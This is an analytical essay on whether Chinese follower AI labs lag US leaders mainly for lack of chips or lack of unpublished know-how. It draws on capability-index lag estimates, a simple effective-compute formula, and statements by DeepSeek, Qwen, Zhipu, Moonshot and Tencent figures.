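# Chips or Know-How: What Holds Back Follower AI Labs

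## Follower labs, computing power and unpublished know-how

A leading lab is a developer whose best general-purpose AI model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. A follower lab builds its own general-purpose models but reaches each level of capability after the leaders. The follower's lag is the time between a leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, came from a developer in the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

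People who study the lag and people who work at follower labs disagree about its cause. Chinese lab heads, above all DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, attribute it to a shortage of advanced chips. Export controls, which are government rules restricting the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, contribute to that shortage. The United States has applied them to China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. The rival explanation is that leading labs have learned a great deal about training models that they do not publish, and followers lose years finding it out for themselves.

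Whether chips or know-how holds back follower labs matters to anyone who wants to slow them down or help them. A government can withhold chips and a lab can withhold papers, and the two measures have very different downsides.

### What labs use compute for

Compute is the computing power a lab can use. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a lab needs it to run experiments, train models and serve users.

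In training, a lab feeds an enormous amount of text and other data through a model over weeks or months to produce the model it releases. Serving means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something. Labs also use compute for experiments to find out what works, including small trial runs, tests of whether a trick that helps a small model still helps a large one, and runs that fail. Most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The Chinese follower labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

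A shortage of chips hurts a lab in three ways. Its final model is smaller or trained on less data. It can serve fewer users, so it has less revenue to buy more chips. It also learns more slowly, because researchers have to wait for machines to test their ideas, and from outside this looks just like a shortage of know-how.

According to Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, and an even smaller fraction of what OpenAI spent.

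### What know-how consists of

Know-how is everything besides compute that makes training work. It includes algorithms, such as two that DeepSeek devised. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the working memory a model keeps while it reads. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a training method that scores a batch of the model's answers against one another, so it doesn't need a second model as judge. Know-how also includes data recipes, which specify which texts to include, in what proportions, and how to clean them, and the engineering skill to keep thousands of chips working on one job without stalling. Finally, it includes knowing which ideas succeed and which are dead ends. A lab that knows which nine out of ten approaches fail at scale can skip them without anyone outside learning that it did.

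The simplest kind of know-how is knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI calls its effect the "four minute mile" effect, because several runners broke four minutes soon after the first showed it was possible. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, the others know the effort is worthwhile and assign many people to it. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and several labs followed within months. A lab can hide how it built such a model, but selling it reveals that it can be built.

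Know-how spreads in other ways too. Researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct methods from public information. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to reproduce some of the leader's results without seeing its methods.

Know-how can explain a follower's lag only if the follower lacks it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates efficiency gains that the whole field shares from gains that belong to one developer. A new algorithm that every lab adopts improves all models but does not change the gap between labs. The secrecy explanation therefore depends on withheld knowledge, the know-how that leading labs have but do not publish.

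Until about 2022, leading labs published most of their important methods. Google's researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper, and OpenAI published its early scaling laws, which relate a model's size and data to its performance. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, and leading labs now publish few of the methods behind their best models. Epoch AI's dataset shows some of this change, with training compute estimates for most Chinese models of 2025 but "Unknown" for most closed American ones. This is weak evidence about methods, though, because most of those Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download their trained parameters and count them, which helps in estimating compute, but the lab may still keep its training methods secret.

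### Which shortage binds

A follower may be short of both chips and know-how. The binding constraint is the shortage whose removal would shorten its lag the most.

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from economics and can mislead here. In a strict bottleneck, only one shortage matters at a time: a bakery with one oven and ten idle bakers gains nothing from an eleventh baker. AI labs are seldom in that position. A lab short of both chips and good algorithms can get better results by improving either one while the other stays the same. One shortage can be binding, in the sense that removing it would help most, while the other still causes a good part of the delay. Chips could therefore be the binding constraint even if secrecy delays followers by half a year.

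### Putting both on one scale

To compare the two shortages, express them in the same unit. Effective compute, E, is a lab's compute C multiplied by the efficiency A with which its know-how turns compute into capability:

E = A × C

Two labs with the same E build equally capable models, whatever the mix. Now let the leader's efficiency grow by a factor a each year and its compute by a factor c, so that its effective compute grows by a × c. The follower stands today where the leader stood t years ago if the leader's present E, divided by (a × c) raised to the power t, equals the follower's E. Solving for t gives the lag in years:

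lag = ln[(A_leader / A_follower) × (C_leader / C_follower)] / ln(a × c)

If c = 4 and a = 3, the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is four times as efficient as the follower and has twenty times the compute. The efficiency gap alone puts the follower ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years behind, or about 7 months. The compute gap alone puts it ln 20 / ln 12 = 1.21 years behind, or about 14 months. Because the logarithm turns the product of the two gaps into a sum, the total lag is the sum of the two delays, about 21 months. Compute is the binding constraint in this example, but know-how still accounts for a third of the lag.

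At these rates, each doubling of a gap adds the same delay of a little over three months, even when the follower's shortage of chips grows from twentyfold to fortyfold.

Because a × c is in the denominator of both terms, the growth rates cancel when the two shortages are compared. The shortage with the larger ratio holds a lab back more, however fast the field progresses. The rates affect only how many months of delay each shortage causes.

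They need checking because people argue about the months. A value of 4 for c fits Epoch AI's older estimate, based on data up to May 2024, that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a factor of five for frontier language models, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, so c = 5 is now the better choice.

The rate for a is much shakier. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between their first period, centred on early 2023, and their last, centred on late 2024. Spread over the time between, that is a little over threefold a year. But Aigazine, summarising Epoch AI's work from spring 2026, reports that software efficiency may be growing close to tenfold a year, with substantial uncertainty. Here is what the choice does to the example:

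| Leader's yearly growth | Fourfold efficiency gap | Twentyfold compute gap | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4, a = 3 | 6.7 months | 14.5 months | 21.2 months |
| c = 5, a = 3 | 6.1 months | 13.3 months | 19.4 months |
| c = 5, a = 10 | 4.3 months | 9.2 months | 13.4 months |

The correction to c makes little difference, but allowing for the doubt about a reduces every figure by a third. When progress is faster, the same gap equals fewer months, because the leader was at the follower's current position more recently.

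### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes steady growth, but growth has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. When the leaders speed up, a follower's lag in months can shrink even if the gap in capability stays the same. An eight-point gap on the index meant a lag of sixteen months at the six points a year typical of non-reasoning models, but means a lag of seven months at the fourteen points a year since.

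It also gives only today's lag, which may change. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, while efficiency grows threefold a year for both, the lag lengthens by a little over two months every year.

The more serious simplification is treating know-how (A) and compute (C) as independent, when each depends on the other. Labs use compute to develop know-how, since most of their compute goes to experiments. A follower's low A may therefore result from a chip shortage two years ago. Some know-how also helps only at scale. Epoch AI cites the Transformer as an innovation whose efficiency gains grow with training compute, so a lab with more compute gets more out of the same idea. According to Aigazine, such scale-dependent changes, together with growing compute, can by themselves explain about 2.2-fold software improvement a year. Because some of what the formula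 counts as A is due to C, splitting the lag into "chips" and "know-how" will tend to understate chips.

Training time adds a delay that belongs to neither term. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's illustration. At the growth rates above, a three-month delay equals roughly a twofold gap in effective compute.

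### How far behind the followers are

The most recent detailed measurements are from summer 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models had been four months behind on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An October 2025 comparison by the same organisation had found a three-month lag.

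The table compares each Chinese model with the first American model that had scored higher. It uses Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, which run to early August 2026.

| Chinese model | Developer | Released | Score | First US model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.0 months |
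| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.7 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 months |

The lag evidently varies among Chinese labs, by a factor of nearly two. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and counting the same way from each end gives a lag of anywhere from under three months to seven months.

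The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, close to the figure in the table. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In offensive computer security, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

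Estimates of the lag varied most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, which implies no lag on that skill. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put it level on a general index with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were then two to three months old. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the overall lag was six months, and at least four, adding that "the months are denser now".

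Government testers were less impressed, though they examined only cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models managed in 20 on average. Chris McGuire, speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, read the assessment as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in this field. The Decoder reported that UK AISI had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

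Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, both too near the ceiling for the test to distinguish them. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by letting the questions get into the training data, but not to a test they have never seen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the unpublished test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

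Test conditions affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, so the versions it tested were slightly stronger than those on sale.

The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into months. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored between o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). It was one month behind if the lag is counted from o1, the first leading model above it, but four months behind if counted from o1-mini, the last one below it. Scores also vary between versions of the index. Two versions of Epoch AI's data differ by 2.5 points on Meta's Muse Spark, which is about two months of frontier progress.

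Some of the most widely quoted figures measure differences in score rather than time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% in October, "the lowest on record". A gap of 3% could be a few weeks' work or a year's, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising.

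All of these methods date a capability by a model's release, so they understate the lead of a lab that finishes a model and holds it back for months.

General-purpose estimates put the stronger Chinese labs roughly four to eight months behind. The formula can also convert that lag into a gap in effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the gap is about 2.5 to 6 times, and if it grows fiftyfold, about 4 to 14 times. The tenfold gap in compute spending would by itself produce a lag of ten months at the slower growth rate and seven at the faster. At the slower rate, the followers are therefore closer than their budgets alone would imply, which leaves no extra delay to attribute to secrecy.

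That result should be treated with caution, because it relies on total spending, while the growth rate c describes training compute. The figures for single models are even stranger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about an eleventh of the training compute of GPT-5, which it nearly matched less than six months later. Taken literally, these figures make Moonshot a few times more efficient than OpenAI. The GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may be wrong, or the tests may overstate Kimi's ability. Distillation could also explain part of the difference. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, concedes that benchmark data alone cannot separate a lab's own progress from what it gained by copying a rival's outputs. If copying closes the gap, the follower's measured A partly reflects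 the leader's know-how, and a short lag is poor evidence that the follower could have found the methods itself.

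## What Chinese lab leaders say holds them back

Measuring the lag doesn't show what causes it. The people who run follower labs know things that outsiders don't, such as how many chips they have, how long their researchers wait for them, and which experiments they never got to run. Leaders of the main Chinese labs spoke at length about what holds them back in July 2024, January 2026 and May 2026. They complained about chips every time, but they also named other problems, some of which more chips wouldn't solve.

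### Liang Wenfeng in July 2024

Liang seldom speaks in public, but in July 2024 he gave a long interview to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, published an annotated English translation titled *Deepseek*.

Liang told the interviewer that he had no plans to raise outside money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek and had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the tech giants.

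Elsewhere in the interview, Liang estimated the gap in know-how. He said the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model structure and "training dynamics" (roughly, how well a model learns over the course of a run) were worse. They needed twice as much again because they got less out of their data, which made a fourfold gap in efficiency. At the growth rates of the time, a gap of that size leaves a follower just under seven months behind. Liang said that people usually put the lag at one or two years, so on these figures know-how explained roughly a quarter to a little over half of it.

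He gave no method for either twofold estimate, though, and he was comparing Chinese labs with rivals that had stopped publishing their methods.

Liang gave little weight to the one-or-two-year figure. The real gap, he said, was "the difference between originality and imitation", and China would always be a follower unless that changed. He said Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. When ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and big technology firms decided that the gap was too wide and went into applications instead. If he was right, some of the lag came from labs that never tried to catch up, and neither chips nor secret methods would have helped them.

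He said the advantage companies gain by keeping their models closed is temporary, and that OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. There are no secrets in technology, he said, "but replication requires time and cost". He gave Nvidia as an example. Its graphics cards are easy to copy in theory, but a newcomer has to build a team from scratch and then catch up with the next generation of cards too, so Nvidia's lead stays wide.

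Secrecy can hold followers back even if they eventually discover a method, because finding it may take them a long time. Liang's "time and cost" allows for that. DeepSeek's experience with multi-head latent attention gives some idea of how long it can take. One young researcher had the idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. A lab that reads DeepSeek's paper can skip a good part of those months.

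Liang said anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster at any time without approval. He may have meant only small jobs, since he added that management allocated resources once an idea showed promise. Even so, DeepSeek could hardly have allowed this in 2024 if a severe chip shortage had left all its researchers queuing.

### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing where senior people from rival Chinese labs discussed the gap in front of an audience. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives the panel in English, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* adds the keynote talks.

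Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the US has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He was more concerned about how the compute is used than about the total. He said OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his team spends most of its compute on delivering to existing customers.

That makes the gap in experiment compute wider than the gap in chips. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's chips and uses half of them for research, while the follower can spare only a fifth of its own. The leader then has 25 times as much compute for experiments. (These shares are invented; Lin gave none.) In his own talk, Lin said his team couldn't run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. Every lab tests ideas on small models, so this is only weak evidence that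 his team was short of compute.

Lin wasn't sure that the shortage was all bad. He said rich labs waste chips on training runs that lead nowhere and have little reason to tune their algorithms and machines to each other, whereas poor labs have to. He also described a mistake unrelated to the shortage. In 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him what models would look like in three years, because a chip takes that long to develop. He wouldn't commit to an answer. Three years later, models were still Transformers, and he regretted not pushing for a chip designed around them.

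The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called that optimistic.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought it highly likely. He named hardware as an obstacle, above all lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. He also said that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for AI. But he gave more weight to what he called subjective factors. Few people in China will bet on a method until somebody has proved that it works, he said, though plenty will work on it after that. Training a model on huge amounts of text is very hard, but since everyone knows it can be done, Chinese teams can work it out within months. Hardly anyone wants to spend years on long-term memory or continual learning (getting a model to keep learning after its training ends), because nobody knows whether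 it can be done.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, was gloomier. He said Chinese labs had released so many good open models that people thought China had overtaken the United States, but the gap "might still be widening" because most American models were closed. He may have meant only that rankings of open models leave out the best American ones, or also that the closed labs had things outsiders could not see. On the panel he acknowledged a gap in foundational research and called adding ever more computing power the dumbest way to make models smarter, which suggests he did not see a shortage of chips as the main problem.

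The measurements since then don't show a widening gap, though they cover only released models.

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, gave a talk almost entirely about efficiency. His team had used Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), to get twice as much out of each token, or fragment of text. That gain is as large as the whole data gap Liang had estimated eighteen months earlier, though the leading labs have almost certainly improved since then too.

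### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time. The round brought in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. During the fundraising he met investors online for four hours. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), a transcript of the meeting leaked on 23 July. The fullest version in circulation is a Chinese document, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full transcript of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor exchange"). The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated parts of it.

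Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on it that day. Bloomberg hadn't verified it either (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

The transcript is probably genuine. The meeting does seem to have happened: Liu's *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (2026) described a "four-hour meeting" with investors a month before the leak. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported in May that Liang was telling investors he would put research ahead of commercial products, which is also the transcript's main theme. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek then suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports about his comments. The simplest explanation is that somebody leaked what he said, though a forgery could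 also have annoyed him.

The document's exact wording and figures are less trustworthy, because the text reads like the output of speech-recognition software. In one sentence Liang plans models with 150, "156" and "255" billion active parameters, where he very likely said 150 and 250. An investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the level of "Office". In context, both are more likely mishearings of Anthropic's models Mythos and Opus, although The Low Down explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software.

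In the transcript, Liang tells the investors that China trails the United States because it lacks resources, by which he means chips. He attributes every difference people notice in talent, model ability or applications to compute. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, so it presumably trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, with far fewer.

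Modern large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Liang said the largest American model used about 800 billion, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. To train a model as big as the American one, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting any chips for research. Even the whole 50 billion yuan wouldn't pay for the training chips. He based the size of DeepSeek's models on what his chips could train, and he hadn't yet reached a point where making them bigger stopped helping.

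He attributes this shortage only partly to export controls. Chinese labs can't buy enough chips, he said, but they also have less capital to invest than American ones, so money had been a problem since 2024. He also said too many Chinese companies build large models. Perhaps three American companies do, while China spreads its chips thinly over many labs that repeat the same work.

### How far behind Liang thinks he is

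Press reports of the meeting give different figures for the lag. Zhang's Yicai report, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives 12 to 18 months, while others give about two years. The reports haven't misquoted Liang, who gives several figures in a single answer: 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then "simply put" two years, and finally one to two years. Throughout, he says DeepSeek does it with one-twentieth of America's compute.

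The choice among these figures matters, because it decides whether chips can explain the whole lag. A twentyfold gap in compute costs a follower 13.3 months if the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and 9.2 months if it grows fiftyfold. Subtracting those from Liang's figures shows how much delay is left for know-how, or anything else, to explain:

| Lag Liang gave | Left over at fifteenfold growth | Left over at fiftyfold growth |
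|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | none | up to 3 months |
| 12 to 18 months | up to 5 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Two years | 11 months | 15 months |

Liang's claim that "all the differences are compute" is about right if the lag is one year. But if the lag is two years and growth is fast, chips would account for well under half of the lag by his own numbers, which would contradict his claim.

Zhang instead takes the one-twentieth to mean that DeepSeek got comparable results with a twentieth of the computing power, which is a claim about efficiency. A lab that matches the leader's results 18 months later with a twentieth of the compute is twenty times as efficient as the leader was when it got them. But the leader has improved since then. If its efficiency grows threefold a year, it is now about 5 times as efficient as it was, and DeepSeek is well ahead of it in know-how. If its efficiency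 grows tenfold a year, it is now about 32 times as efficient, and DeepSeek is behind. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to say which lab is ahead.

Liang's figures are probably not precise enough to support these calculations. He called them a "narrative" and said he wanted to rewrite it so that DeepSeek was three to six months behind and used a fraction of America's compute. CAISI had put DeepSeek's released V4 Pro model about eight months behind, which was already a smaller gap than the one Liang gave. He may have been counting models that American labs hadn't released, since he told the investors that the gap to one unreleased model was especially large. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after the meeting, and *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) then quoted analysts who talked of a gap of "weeks".

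### Remarks that don't fit

Liang also told the investors several things that are hard to square with compute as the only cause.

The most important obstacle concerns annotation, the work of writing and checking the examples a model learns from after its initial training. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek would now spend more on this later stage, Liang answered that the gap was mainly in high-quality annotated data and that the bottleneck was time. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He added that neither money nor chips limited how fast they could expand, and he expected them to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

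A little earlier he had said that good annotation costs as much in China as in America, and that a company with DeepSeek's capital couldn't pay for enough of it. That contradicts what he later said about money, but he didn't say in either answer that a shortage of chips was an obstacle.

Liang also takes annotation seriously. He called data almost half of a model, and said that half of his core researchers, the most important people in the company, were labelling data. He doesn't explain why Chinese labs started so late on it. They may not have known how much the leaders were gaining from annotation, in which case the leaders' secrecy delayed them. Or they may have known but been unable to afford it.

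Another investor asked Liang how he divided researchers between continual learning and safer goals. He said there was nothing to divide, because exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can put a hand into. But he had also complained that a lack of compute left his people with too few chances to experiment. The two remarks are compatible if coming up with ideas takes little compute but testing them in a large model takes a lot. He did say that tuning and releasing models and testing their efficiency takes resources.

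Liang also said that DeepSeek set its prices so that a server earned back its cost in ten months, and that Alibaba or Tencent would have costs several times higher because they hadn't done the same optimisation. DeepSeek gives its models away, publishes its methods, and by his account will tell a competitor how to reproduce them. All these companies face the same export controls, so a difference that large has to come mostly from know-how. Liang was boasting to investors, and he was talking about running models, not training them. But if labs struggle to use methods that DeepSeek has explained, they must find it even harder to reproduce methods that OpenAI has never described.

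He also said that demand rather than compute would eventually limit what DeepSeek could earn from business customers with current technology. If he is right, the chip shortage hurts DeepSeek more in training and research than in serving users.

Early in the meeting Liang said that resources were "not a problem" and that keeping his team together was the company's only core interest. Later he called resources the biggest bottleneck. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because he was answering different questions. The first was whether DeepSeek would reach its goal at all, and he thought that shortages of anything but people could only delay it, perhaps by a year. The second was why it trailed the Americans. His first answer does show that he thinks the know-how is in his staff. He had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's moat was its staff and the know-how they accumulated, and two years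 later he still feared losing people more than anything else.

### Moonshot and Tencent

Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing power. According to Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the company had already turned down corporate partners in 2024 for lack of compute, and research and customers now compete for the same chips. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, subscribers complained that they hit their usage limits after a few complicated tasks. One developer compared two accounts and calculated that the old plan had bought 1.94 times as much use as the new one.

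Refusing paying customers costs money, so this is better evidence than a complaint in an interview. But it is evidence of a shortage of computing power for serving users, not necessarily for training models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, in the same month it ran out of capacity for more subscribers.

When shareholders asked Tencent's head, Ma Huateng, on 13 May whether the company was falling behind in AI, he compared its position to being aboard a leaking ship. ZhiKe AI, in *Leaking Ship, Still Aboard*, lists the leaks as weak underlying capabilities, cautious spending on compute, data that departments kept to themselves, and friction between those departments. The article mixes Ma's remarks with commentary, so he may not have named all four. If the list is roughly right, Tencent was short of compute partly because it chose to spend cautiously,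 and its other problems were organisational, as Liang had said of Chinese companies in 2024.

### Motives

Liang had an obvious reason to blame chips in May 2026, because he was asking investors for money and chips are the one shortage they can help with. But he also told them that their money wouldn't buy a model as big as the largest American one, and that he'd struggle to spend it because he couldn't find enough chips at a reasonable price. These admissions suggest that he wasn't blaming chips only to close the deal.

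His eagerness to buy chips is weaker evidence than it looks. He said he would turn all the money into chips within six months if he could, and would pay extra for them. He also said that each chip earned back its price in ten months. At that rate of return, buying more makes sense even for a lab that already has enough chips for its research.

Wanting the export controls lifted is a less convincing motive. An American official who hears that chips are the only thing holding China back will conclude that the controls work and should stay. Trivium China summarized the leak that way, naming compute as the one thing keeping Chinese labs from catching up. A Chinese executive trying to influence Washington would do better to say that the controls had failed. Liang was also speaking in private, and the meeting's host asked the investors not to share the numbers, particularly chip counts.

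Liang said that there was almost no difference between Chinese and American researchers, and attributed what difference there was to compute. His chief worry was keeping his researchers, so he was unlikely to hurt their morale by saying they were less capable.

Labs also have reasons to understate how many chips they have. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek can buy some chips that don't comply with the rules, so its allocation from Huawei is less important. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls the remark revealing. Because it could get the company into trouble, there is reason to think that he was speaking frankly and to doubt any official count. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported allegations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and extracted capabilities from American models while it developed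 Kimi K3. A lab accused of both has good reason to present itself as short of chips and skilled at using the few it has.

An outside estimate of DeepSeek's chip supply is much higher than Liang's figure. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H-series. About a year and a half later, Liang put the number at 20,000, mostly new. Either Patel guessed much too high, or Liang left something out. If Patel was right, DeepSeek's shortage is much milder than the one-twentieth figure suggests.

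What lab leaders say against their own interest, then, deserves more weight. A lab head who blames imitation, timidity or a late start on data, rather than chips, is blaming people like himself instead of Washington. Days after his company listed its shares in Hong Kong, Tang said that the gap might be widening, which was unlikely to please new shareholders. Yao had just joined Tencent when he said that Chinese labs avoid risky ideas. Even self-criticism can be salesmanship, and Liang's complaint in 2024 that Chinese companies only imitate made DeepSeek look like the exception. Still, these admissions together suggest that compute explains less than Liang claimed in the investor meeting.

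### What followers can't see

Even honest testimony can understate missing know-how, because a lab head can count the chips the lab lacks but not the methods that nobody there has heard of. When a leading lab trains a better model with better methods, the follower sees the better model and the leading lab's far larger supply of chips, and will tend to credit the chips with the whole difference.

Liang's figure of 800 billion parameters, for example, must be an estimate or a rumour, because the American labs don't disclose the sizes of their models. He told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't match Anthropic's unreleased model (if that is the one he meant) without building a larger one. If the American model is smaller than he thinks, more of its advantage comes from know-how, but he has no way to tell whether it is.

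He also said that nobody in the world had found a method for continual learning that really works, though he could know only that nobody had published one.

Because of this blind spot, followers will tend to underestimate how much the leading labs withhold, even when they are sincere. A follower could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a lead to secret techniques when it comes only from having more chips, but none of these lab leaders talked that way.

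Yao was better placed to judge than the others, since he had worked at OpenAI and then at a Chinese lab. In Geopolitechs' transcript of the panel, he never says that Chinese labs are missing methods that OpenAI keeps to itself. This is only weak evidence that they aren't, because people who leave a lab are seldom free to discuss its unpublished work, especially in public. His estimate that Chinese teams need a few months to work out a proven method is more useful. However, his example was initial training on text, and leading labs published a great deal about that before they became more secretive. A method they never described could take longer.

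## The argument that secrecy costs followers years

People who have worked at the leading labs can see what those labs withhold from followers. Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and published an essay on the future of AI that June. He argued that the algorithms American labs were developing in secret would soon matter more than having ten or a hundred times as many chips.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

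Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used to train the best models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better algorithms multiplied the effect of that compute by about another 3.2 each year. By his estimates, know-how therefore contributed about as much to progress as added compute did.

The basic recipe, training a large Transformer on text from the internet, was already public. So were refinements such as DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, which labs can use to divide their compute between a bigger model and more data. Aschenbrenner thought this was why open models were still fairly good in 2024. By then, he said, nearly all frontier progress came from inside labs that had stopped publishing. He expected the gaps between labs to widen, American labs to pull ahead of foreign ones, and open models to fall behind closed ones.

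His most important premise is that labs were running out of internet text, so adding chips to the old recipe would soon stop working. The leaders were looking for a replacement in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and in text written by models. A follower without the replacement would be stuck at this "data wall" however many chips it bought. If he was right, the formula E = A × C overstates how well followers can do, because in it extra compute can make up for any missing method.

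He concluded that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

His precedent came from nuclear physics. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor and kept the result secret at Leo Szilard's urging. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. A secret like that can delay a rival by more than the time needed to rediscover it, because the rival doesn't know there is anything to look for.

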